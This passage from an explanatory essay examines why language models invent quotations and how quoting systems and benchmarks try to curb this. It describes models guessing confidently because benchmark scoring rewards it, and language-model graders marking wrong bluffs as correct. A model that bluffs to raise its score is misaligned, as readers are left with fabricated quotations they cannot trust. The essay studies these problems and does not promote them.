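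The question about Batkin activated features related to sports, which made the model more likely to name a sport, and a group of "can't answer" features, which made it more likely to apologize. The second effect was stronger, so the model apologized. The features that switch on the "can't answer" group are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so refusal seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the group's activity further.

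To give an informative answer, the model must therefore suppress the refusal. In a question about Michael Jordan, his name activates features related to him, which activate more general features for known people and known answers. These general features inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "Basketball".

When the researchers then forced the "known answer" features on during the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

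An error Claude made without any interference is more relevant to quotations. The researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it chose "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is real and famous, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, Claude said it couldn't name one with confidence.

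The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined the Karpathy question too, and when they activated them for Batson, it made up an answer. Whether Claude declined apparently depended on whether it recognized the name, even if it couldn't recall a paper by that person. When it didn't decline, the most plausible answer for a deep learning researcher was the title of a famous deep learning paper.

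Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals with a different tool, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into simpler components. Some components indicated that the model recognized an athlete or a film, and others that it didn't. Adjusting them could make a model refuse questions about things it had information on, or invent details about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers identified these components in a model without chat training, but the same components also controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training may give an existing signal a new use. Lindsey and colleagues add to this account by describing the default refusal that the recognition signal switches off.

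Some of the researchers' results didn't fit their explanation. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question. They also had to push features well beyond normal levels to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to present. The experiments are good evidence that this mechanism exists in one small model, but they can't show how many false answers it causes.

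### Recognizing a speaker without having the sentence

Lindsey and colleagues tested names and paper titles, so applying their findings to quotations is an inference, though a natural one. If a user asks for a quotation from the journalist Kara Swisher about AI, the model's familiarity with either her name or the subject might suppress the refusal. But the model can recognize Swisher without having memorized any sentence of hers about AI, and it may instead rebuild one from the gist of her views.

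If this is right, models should fabricate quotations most often for moderately famous people. For a line as famous as "I have a dream", the model recognizes the speaker and has memorized the words. For a complete unknown, it should still decline. The people in between are academics, commentators and executives whose names appear often enough in the training data for the model to recognize, but whose individual sentences mostly appear once or twice. Many of the people whom Vandermeersch and Rosenbaum misquoted belong to this group, but that is weak support because writers seldom want quotations from unknown people. A better test would be to ask models for quotations from people at several levels of fame and count the refusals and fabrications separately.

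The mechanism also can't explain every false quotation. The lawyers in *Mata* received invented decisions with invented names, which no model could have recognized from its training.

The position of a quotation within an answer may also matter. The Batkin refusal begins with the first word of the reply, where an apology fits easily, but a quotation often comes in the middle of a paragraph, after words such as "As Swisher has argued". In another of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, a word puzzle led Claude to start answering a request that it would normally refuse. Claude broke off only when it began a new sentence, with "However". The puzzle worked somewhat better when the researchers told Claude not to use punctuation. That experiment involved a dangerous request rather than missing knowledge. But if missing knowledge works the same way, a model that has already written an opening quotation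 mark will tend to finish the quotation before it can stop.

### Facts that appear only once

The circuit study shows how a refusal can fail, but the model must also produce a false answer in its place. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain where such answers come from, using birthdays as an example. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

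Nobody can work out a birthday from other facts. Einstein's appears in the training data many times, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Counting the facts that appear once helps estimate how many are missing altogether.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. If someone collected more statements from the same sources, about 20% would probably be about people who weren't in the data. This method of estimating goes back to Alan Turing. A model can't have learned those missing people's birthdays, and if it names a date anyway, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

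Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to imitate a large collection of text. In simplified form:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − small corrections

The corrections are small if there is a lot of training data, each question has many plausible wrong answers, and the model is well calibrated. Calibration means that the model's probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 30% of the statements it assigns a 30% probability are true. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. The theorem extends an earlier one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't allow for users' questions or "I don't know" answers.

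The theorem follows from a broader result that producing true statements is harder than recognizing them. Suppose a program sorts a list of statements, half of them true, as true or false by the probability the model gives each one. If the program missorts 10%, the model will produce false statements at least about 20% of the time, apart from similar corrections. The poetry tests fit this pattern, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 could nearly always pick out a line by Hafez but could rarely write it.

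A request for a quotation, like a request for a birthday, has only one correct answer, but it has far more plausible wrong answers than the 364 for a birthday. Most remarks by most public figures probably appear in one article or in none. A remark that appears once is also harder to retain than a date, since Huang and colleagues found that models could repeat only about 12 tokens of a text after a single exposure. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to quotations, though, because it assumes that the correct answer is random, and a politician's next sentence is partly predictable from earlier speeches.

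Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that had a calculator and a fixed list of questions with answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The theorem does not cover such a program, because it applies only to models that imitate human text well, and this one would imitate it poorly. Later training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it is unsure.

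### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to teach models to decline because of how they are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can gain a point by guessing but can't lose one.

Suppose a test asks for 100 quotations and gives one point for each correct answer. Two models have each memorised the same 50. For the other 50, a guess has a 10% chance of being right, which is generous for exact wording. One model declines those 50 and scores 50 points. The other guesses at them and can expect 55 points, so it ranks higher even though it has fabricated about 45 quotations.

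With a one-point penalty per error, the first model still scores 50, but the second drops to about 10 (55 right minus 45 wrong).

The paper proposes that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

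This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so it pays to answer only above the stated threshold. For thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
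| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Declining to answer always scores zero, so if wrong answers aren't penalized, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers to discourage guessing.

Kalai and colleagues think the existing tests for hallucination can't do enough to reduce it while the best-known tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might still rate that answer below a fair one that contains made-up information.

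### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience is one of the tests that do penalize errors. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer does not change it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in *AA-Omniscience* for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) made much the same argument as Kalai and colleagues about the incentive to attempt every question.

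Results from September 2026 show how much the scoring rule matters. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50%, a 13-point lead for GPT-6 Astra if only right answers counted. But Argon declined far more often when it lacked the answer, and with points deducted for errors, the two scored almost the same, 43 and 42.

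The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59%, it gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40.

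In October, the firm switched to a revised set of questions. The rates below for the two Google models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the firm's published scores.

| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
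|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | about 12–21% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score on the test even though it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, because it gets 79% right and has relatively few left to guess on. The right-hand column is more useful for everyday questions, but the guessing rate is more relevant for someone who wants an obscure quotation, which the model probably hasn't memorised.

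These rates also depend on the questions. Argon's was 15% on the original set and 4% on the revised one, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed (51% and 50%). Companies may also use "hallucination rate" to mean something else. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave its rate as 4.2% and, later the same day, as 2%, figures so far from 50% that they almost certainly measure something different.

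AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, so its rates don't show whether a model that declines to name a date would still invent a quotation halfway through an essay.

The results help to assess the argument about incentives. When the test was new, in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53%, but guessed on 88% of the remaining questions, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Less than a year later, Argon had similar accuracy and a guessing rate of 15% on the original questions. A developer can evidently greatly reduce guessing without losing much accuracy, which supports Kalai and colleagues' view that hallucination isn't inevitable.

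But Google and OpenAI compete on the same leaderboards, so right-or-wrong scoring can't by itself explain why their models now differ so much. Ignorance of the problem can't explain it either, since three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. Guessing raises a model's score, but each company decides how much that score matters to it. The leaderboards are changing slowly. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives a 5% weight to avoiding false answers in its main index, compared with 10% for accuracy on the same questions.

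Penalties might also reduce false quotations less than other factual errors, because graders can only penalize errors they notice. A grader can check a birthday against an answer key, but a grader marking an essay would have to look up every quotation in it. Language models do much of this grading, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these models sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct. An essay with a lively false quotation could then score higher than one in which the writer model admits it has no quotation.

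Penalties also work only if the model has some usable measure of its own uncertainty. If the model gives a false quotation a 95% chance of being right, even a nine-point penalty won't make declining the better choice.

### Signs that a model is inventing

There is some evidence that models have such a measure. Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, looked for invented books and articles without consulting any outside source. They repeatedly questioned the model about each reference it had produced, both directly, by asking whether the reference existed, and indirectly, by asking for details such as its authors. Models including GPT-4 often gave inconsistent lists of authors for invented references, but often recalled the authors accurately for real ones. Kalai's three birthdays show the same kind of inconsistency.

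A user could try this with a quotation by asking where and when the speaker said it in several separate conversations, so that the model can't copy its first answer from the context. If the model invented the quotation, it probably has no fixed occasion to go with it, so the answers should vary. The method might also catch some misattributions. A model that credits the ImageNet paper to Karpathy may well name the right authors when asked who wrote it.

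Another approach is to read the model's internal activity. Ferrando and colleagues found signals that can indicate that a model lacks information about a person before it starts to answer. But a signal that responds to the speaker's name could be falsely reassuring about a quotation, as it was with Karpathy. The "known answer" features were still weaker for him than for Jordan, so a program that measured their strength might have raised a warning. A useful detector for quotations would need to respond to the sentence as well as the speaker.

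Ordinary users can't see any of this. They can ask the chatbot how confident it is, but the reply is more generated text. Later training may also make the model's probabilities less informative. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

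Repeated questioning works because an invented detail tends to change from one answer to the next, but a popular misquotation stays the same. Suppose a model produces "Play it again, Sam" in 95% of its answers when a user asks for the famous line from *Casablanca*. The chance that ten answers all give this line is about 60% (0.95¹⁰), whereas a newly invented sentence would hardly ever come out the same ten times. Indirect questions wouldn't help much either, because the websites that repeat the misquotation also give the correct film, characters and scene. An internal signal for familiar sentences would presumably respond to the misquotation too. Agreement shows that the training data strongly favor a wording, which in this case is wrong.

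Disagreement between repeated samples can also mislead. Llama 1 13B had memorised a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, but its samples would often differ because a slightly wrong version was about as likely as the exact words. Someone has to compare the words with the film or the novel to find either error.

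## Systems designed to quote exactly

Programs can easily do the tedious work of comparing a quotation with its source. Developers have also tried to make this comparison unnecessary by designing systems that quote exactly. Some systems encourage a model to repeat text from its training data, while others make it copy from a document it is given. Copying from a supplied document has worked much better, but an exact quotation can still mislead.

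### Quoting from training data

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, borrowed a phrase from journalism. They added an instruction such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to the end of a question and measured how much of Wikipedia's wording the answer repeated. Their measure, QUIP-Score, takes every stretch of 25 consecutive characters in the answer, or about five words, and checks whether it appears anywhere in Wikipedia:

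QUIP-Score = stretches found in Wikipedia ÷ all stretches in the answer

Wikipedia's own pages scored 99.9%, and documents drawn at random from a larger collection averaged 17%.

The instruction had only a small effect on ChatGPT. On questions people had typed into Google, it raised the score from 32.8% to 34.3% and the share of correct answers from 32.9% to 34.8%. A prompt announcing "a direct quote" from Wikipedia raised the score to 33.8% but lowered the share of correct answers to 27.6%.

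Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, tried to train a model to quote, using a method called Quote-Tuning that needed no human judges. They collected several answers from the model to each of 20,000 questions and computed each answer's QUIP-Score. They then looked for pairs of answers that were similar in length but whose scores differed by more than a set margin, and labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. If several pairs qualified, they kept the one with the highest average score, and if none did, they dropped the question. Finally, they trained the model to make the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely.

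Quote-Tuning raised the score of the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 34.9% to 54.5% on the Google questions. On questions from a Reddit forum, which the training hadn't included, the score rose from 26.8% to 41.4%. The largest gain, from 25.7% to 59.2%, came when the version without chat training continued passages from Wikipedia. But the original chat model reached 50.4% on the Google questions when the researchers collected 32 answers to each and kept the one with the most overlap, so it could already produce much of the copied wording without Quote-Tuning.

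In one example, the original model was asked who had won the most NBA MVP awards and wrongly named LeBron James. After Quote-Tuning, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and repeated Wikipedia's phrase "record six times". However, the answer contains no quotation marks, so a reader can't see which words came from Wikipedia.

A quotation can also have a high overlap score without being exact. Suppose the trusted text contains Rick's real line from *Casablanca* and nothing similar, and a model writes "start" instead of "beginning". Of the altered line's 35 stretches of 25 characters, 29 include part of the wrong word, so the score is only 17%. In an otherwise perfect passage of 1,000 characters, the same error would affect 29 of 976 stretches, and the score would be 97%. A passage that joined half a paragraph from each of two articles would score slightly higher, although neither article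 contains it.

The score is even less informative about attribution. The program checks whether a stretch of text appears somewhere in Wikipedia, but does not identify the page or who said it. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they can attribute text only to Wikipedia as a whole, not to individual articles.

In later experiments, by contrast, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make models copy less from memory unless the user allowed it. Other researchers have built tools that show where a model's words appear in its training data.

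### Tracing an answer to its training text

The best-known of these tools is OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models. It highlights stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and lets the user open documents that contain them. This is more useful than an overlap score because the user can read the surrounding text and see who is speaking.

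The tool depends on public training data, so outsiders can't build an equivalent for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A match also doesn't show that the model took its words from the displayed document. A famous sentence may appear in thousands of documents, and a model can produce an ordinary phrase without having memorised it.

For someone checking a quotation, popular misquotations are a bigger problem, because a line such as "Play it again, Sam" would match many web pages. A missing match is also inconclusive, since a genuine quotation may be absent from the training data, perhaps because the speaker said it last week. A small difference in punctuation can also split an exact match into two shorter ones.

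### Restricting the model to a document's words

A model copies from a document in its context partly by using attention to find where the words it has just written appear in the document, which is why repetitive text causes copying errors. In small models trained to copy, Wen and colleagues found signs that the model also tracks its position in the text. This tracking becomes unreliable when the text is longer than the texts used in training.

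A developer can remove the risk of miscopying by restricting what the model may write. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system with 280 billion parameters that did this. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google and gave the model text from the resulting pages. The model then wrote a short answer, the title of a page and a supporting quotation, separated by special symbols. Once the model began the quotation, the program allowed it to write only text that matched the retrieved page.

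Suppose a model is quoting the Payne family's statement from a page that contains the words "kind, funny and brave soul". After "kind," the model gives "loving" a probability of 60% and "funny" 30%, so without a restriction it would probably write "loving". A program that checks the page removes "loving" and every other token that doesn't continue the page's text, which leaves "funny".

This restriction makes every quotation match the retrieved text by design. Without it, the model produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time after a brief round of training. However, the restriction doesn't help the model choose a useful passage. When Menick and colleagues applied it to a version that had seen only a few examples of the task, human raters accepted 21% of that version's answers to questions from Reddit, compared with 67% for the best trained version.

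The raters accepted an answer if it was a reasonable reply and the quotation was enough to show that it was true. On 115 questions from Google users, they accepted 80% of the answers from GopherCite's best version, compared with 83.5% when people had selected the answers and evidence. GopherCite generated up to 64 candidate answers to each question, and a second model, trained on raters' preferences, picked the best.

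GopherCite also used the second model's score to decide when to decline, replying "I don't know" if even the best candidate scored below a set threshold. When it declined 30% of the questions, the share of acceptable answers among the rest rose above 90% for the Google questions and above 80% for the Reddit ones. This is a practical version of the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues later proposed for tests, although the score measures how good an answer looks to raters, not only whether its quotation is accurate.

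### Choosing a passage and letting software insert it

GopherCite's model still wrote each quotation token by token, under supervision. In a simpler design, the model doesn't write the quotations. Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, argues that any information that passes through a language model may be "tainted", and that even a low rate of invented text is unacceptable in health care. Willison (2024), in *Deterministic Quoting*, explains that the model chooses which section to quote, and an ordinary database lookup fetches the words. The application displays them differently from the model's commentary, so the reader knows which parts are exact.

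Suppose software numbers the sentences of a report, and the model answers a question with "see sentence 12". The software then prints sentence 12. If the model should have chosen sentence 13, the quotation is irrelevant but still genuine. If the report failed to load, the software has no sentences to print.

Anthropic offers developers a similar feature called Citations, which Willison (2025) described in *Anthropic's new Citations API* on January 24. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Citations*, the software divides each document into sentences before passing it to Claude. Claude writes its answer and uses a standard format to mark which sentences support each claim. The software converts these marks into the quoted text and its location, which is a range of characters in a plain text file or a range of pages in a PDF.

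The protection covers only the text that the software supplies. Claude also writes prose around the citations, and it generates any quotations in that prose the same way it generates the rest of its text. A developer who wants exact quotations has to display the supplied text.

According to the documentation, Claude may also return few or no citations if a developer demands a particular data format, and a citation isn't guaranteed for every item. Claude can't cite scanned PDFs without extractable text. Anthropic's documentation used to say that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", but the current version omits this sentence. A valid pointer shows that a passage exists, but the reader must still judge whether it supports the claim.

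There is little public evidence of how well Citations performs. Anthropic (2025) quotes an early customer, the financial software company Endex, as saying that the feature reduced "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0%. These figures combine two kinds of error, and Anthropic (2025) does not describe the test.

Choosing the right passage seems to be harder than quoting it exactly. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system that answers questions by extracting text from more than 100,000 research papers on language technology. People marked the relevant passages for a set of test questions. A small model trained for the task found 45% of the words they had marked, and 65% of the words it selected were among them. Mistral Small, a general-purpose model, found 56% of the marked words, but only 40% of the words it selected were relevant. An answer could therefore quote every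 paper exactly and still omit about half of the relevant text.

For some documents, extracting exact passages may be better than writing a summary. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, recommend extraction for operating procedures, staff policies and other guidelines, because rewriting them can introduce false information. A nurse would probably find it easier to notice that an extract doesn't answer the question than to spot a changed dose in a fluent paragraph.

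### How well models copy from supplied documents

Most chatbots still write quotations token by token, so their copying accuracy matters. Zhang and colleagues tested copying on contracts, scientific articles, code and long random strings resembling security keys. They counted an output as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly, apart from spacing differences such as blank lines.

| Model | Contracts | Scientific articles | Code | Random strings |
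|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.0% | 77.2% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.8% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.3% | 80.0% | 65.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3% | 77.2% | 80.3% | 67.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 19.1% | 41.4% | 96.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.7% | 68.3% | 54.1% | 53.6% |

All the models in the table except DeepSeek V4 Pro are small, so the table is a poor guide to the best chatbots. DeepSeek's results are more informative. It copied random strings almost perfectly, even though knowledge of language couldn't help it guess the next character, but it got barely half of the contract clauses exactly right. Its difficulty with contracts was therefore probably mostly with the task's other requirements, which were to decide where a clause began and ended, keep the heading and numbering, and put everything into a structured format.

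Qwen3 8B's score rose from 16% to 96% after it was trained on 658 contract examples, which supports this explanation. The model must already have been able to copy the clauses, and mostly hadn't learned what the researchers counted as a complete answer.

Zhang and colleagues tried a restriction like GopherCite's on the three smallest models in the table, but the models' average score hardly changed (51.9% without it and 51.6% with it). The team's own add-on, CopyGen, raised the average to 70.3%. It predicts when to start copying and how far to continue, then checks the proposed passage token by token.

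In one of their examples, they asked a model for the full description of a procedure in a scientific article, and it stopped after the first sentence. The missing sentence explained what the researchers had done with the control cells. Every word in the shortened extract was correct, and a reader could easily miss the omission.

Accuracy also depends on the length of the document. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) gave models a transcript of the U.S. Congress and a quotation, and asked for the start and end times of the matching sentences. This tests whether a model can find a passage, as quotation by location requires, rather than copy it. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed well on transcripts of up to about 400,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell to about 87% at 500,000 tokens and 84% at 900,000. When the quotation's wording differed slightly from the transcript's, accuracy at 900,000 tokens was about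 69%.

Many of the errors were off by exactly one sentence. With the worst layout, which put the question after the transcript, these made up 12–16% of the answers. Putting the question first and each sentence before its time codes reduced them to about 5%. In an application that quotes by location, such an error would produce a genuine quotation with a sentence missing or a neighboring one added.

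The amount of text to copy also matters. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), models had to copy lists of high-precision numbers into computer code. Some reliably copied 100 numbers, but none produced a perfect copy of 300 or 500. The test was strict, as exact quotation is, and counted a reformatted number as an error even if its value was unchanged.

Short quotations from ordinary speech may be much easier to reproduce exactly. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis* (2025), a researcher used a model to analyze interviews and checked 21 of the 273 quotations it extracted. All 21 appeared word for word in the interviews. The paper contrasts this with another study, whose results implied that all of a model's quotations were fabricated. The check isn't conclusive, because even if 13% of the quotations were wrong, a sample of 21 would contain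 no errors about one time in 20. But the contrast suggests that the procedure can greatly affect accuracy. None of these tests measures how often the leading chatbots misquote ordinary prose as documents get longer.

### A small exact-match check

The simplest automatic check searches the source for the quoted words. McCammon recommends ordinary search over a language model for this, because it is faster, cheaper and perfectly reliable when the words really are identical. The difficulty is that text can differ in ways that don't matter. Suppose an invented news page contains this passage, with line breaks as shown:

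> Mayor Lund said, “We cannot promise a new bridge this year. The city’s budget won’t stretch to it.” Her deputy, Omar Reyes, replied, “We should promise one anyway.”

A strict check looks for the same characters in the same order. A more tolerant check first straightens curly quotation marks and apostrophes and replaces each line break with a space. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the check splits it there and looks for the pieces in order.

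| Quotation in a chatbot's answer | Strict check | Tolerant check | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city's budget won't stretch to it", with straight apostrophes | Not found | Found | Accurate |
| "a new bridge this year" | Not found | Found | Accurate |
| "We cannot promise a new bridge ... The city's budget won't stretch to it" | Not found | Found | Accurate |
| "We ... promise a new bridge this year" | Not found | Found | Reverses the meaning |
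| "We should promise one anyway", credited to Lund | Found | Found | Wrong speaker |
| "No podemos prometer un puente nuevo este año" | Not found | Not found | Fair Spanish translation |

The strict check wrongly rejects each of the first three quotations. It rejects the budget quotation only because the apostrophes have a different shape, and the bridge quotation because the source breaks the line after "this". It can also wrongly reject a quotation from a PDF if the PDF text splits a word with a hyphen at the end of a line.

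The tolerant check accepts those three but misses a serious error in the fourth, where the ellipsis removed "cannot". A developer could have a person review every quotation that contains an ellipsis. Both checks also miss the wrong speaker because they don't cover the name.

If the check also allowed a small edit distance, it could accept a quotation that reverses the speaker's meaning. Deleting "not" from Lund's "We cannot promise a new bridge this year" removes three of its 40 characters, or 7.5%. A check that allowed a 10% difference would therefore accept "We can promise a new bridge this year".

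Ignoring quotation marks is also risky. ChatGPT's false quotation would pass a check that deleted the marks from the news reports about Trudeau and the "stupid" trade war.

Adjusting for punctuation doesn't help the check when a quotation has been translated. The check can search for the Spanish sentence in a published Spanish version of the article, if there is one. Otherwise a person or a model has to compare the meanings. This can show that the translation is fair, but not that Lund spoke those words, so the quotation should be labeled as a translation.

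### What exact copying leaves open

A system can quote exactly and still choose a misleading extract. GopherCite's raters saw the quotation and the title of its page, and the model that scored its answers saw only the quotation. Neither could tell whether the next sentence on the page reversed the claim. Menick and colleagues acknowledge the risk of cherry-picking and suggest a second system that would look for evidence against each claim. Dividing documents into sentences, as Citations does, prevents a model from dropping "not" from a sentence, but the model can still leave out the sentence that follows.

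The location of a quotation also doesn't show who said it, so a system that copies perfectly could still credit Svyrydenko's words to Zelensky, as ChatGPT did. For interviews and debates, developers can reduce this risk by putting each speaker's turn in a separate block that includes the speaker's name. Anthropic lists transcripts among the uses for blocks that developers define themselves. News articles are harder to divide this way because a reporter may name the speaker several sentences before the quotation.

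An exact quotation can come from a source that is wrong. GopherCite quoted pages returned by Google without checking whether they were reliable. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and supported this with an exact quotation about the company's slogan. On a set of questions designed to expose common misconceptions, raters judged 59% of the answers from one version of GopherCite to be reasonable and supported by the quotation, but only 22% to be both true and informative. A system could also copy a misquotation exactly from its source, such as the words that Ars Technica falsely attributed to Shambaugh.

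A source may exist in more than one version. The Congressional Record, the official account of debates in the U.S. Congress, is lightly edited, so a quotation that matches it exactly can differ from a recording of the same speech. McCammon built his system because he needed to match the Record with recordings. Web pages change too, and a link normally opens the current version even if the system copied its quotation from an earlier one. A saved copy with a date would let readers check the text the system used.

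A link can also lead to the right document but the wrong page. *AtomCite* (2026) tested whether models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could detect and repair such errors. On artificial examples from two document collections, the models correctly judged whether the cited page supported the claim about 95% of the time for one collection and 87% for the other. Finding a better page was harder. When the models proposed replacements for naturally occurring errors, only 51–59% of the proposed pages were on the researchers' list of pages with suitable evidence. The list was incomplete, so some of the other proposals may have been right.
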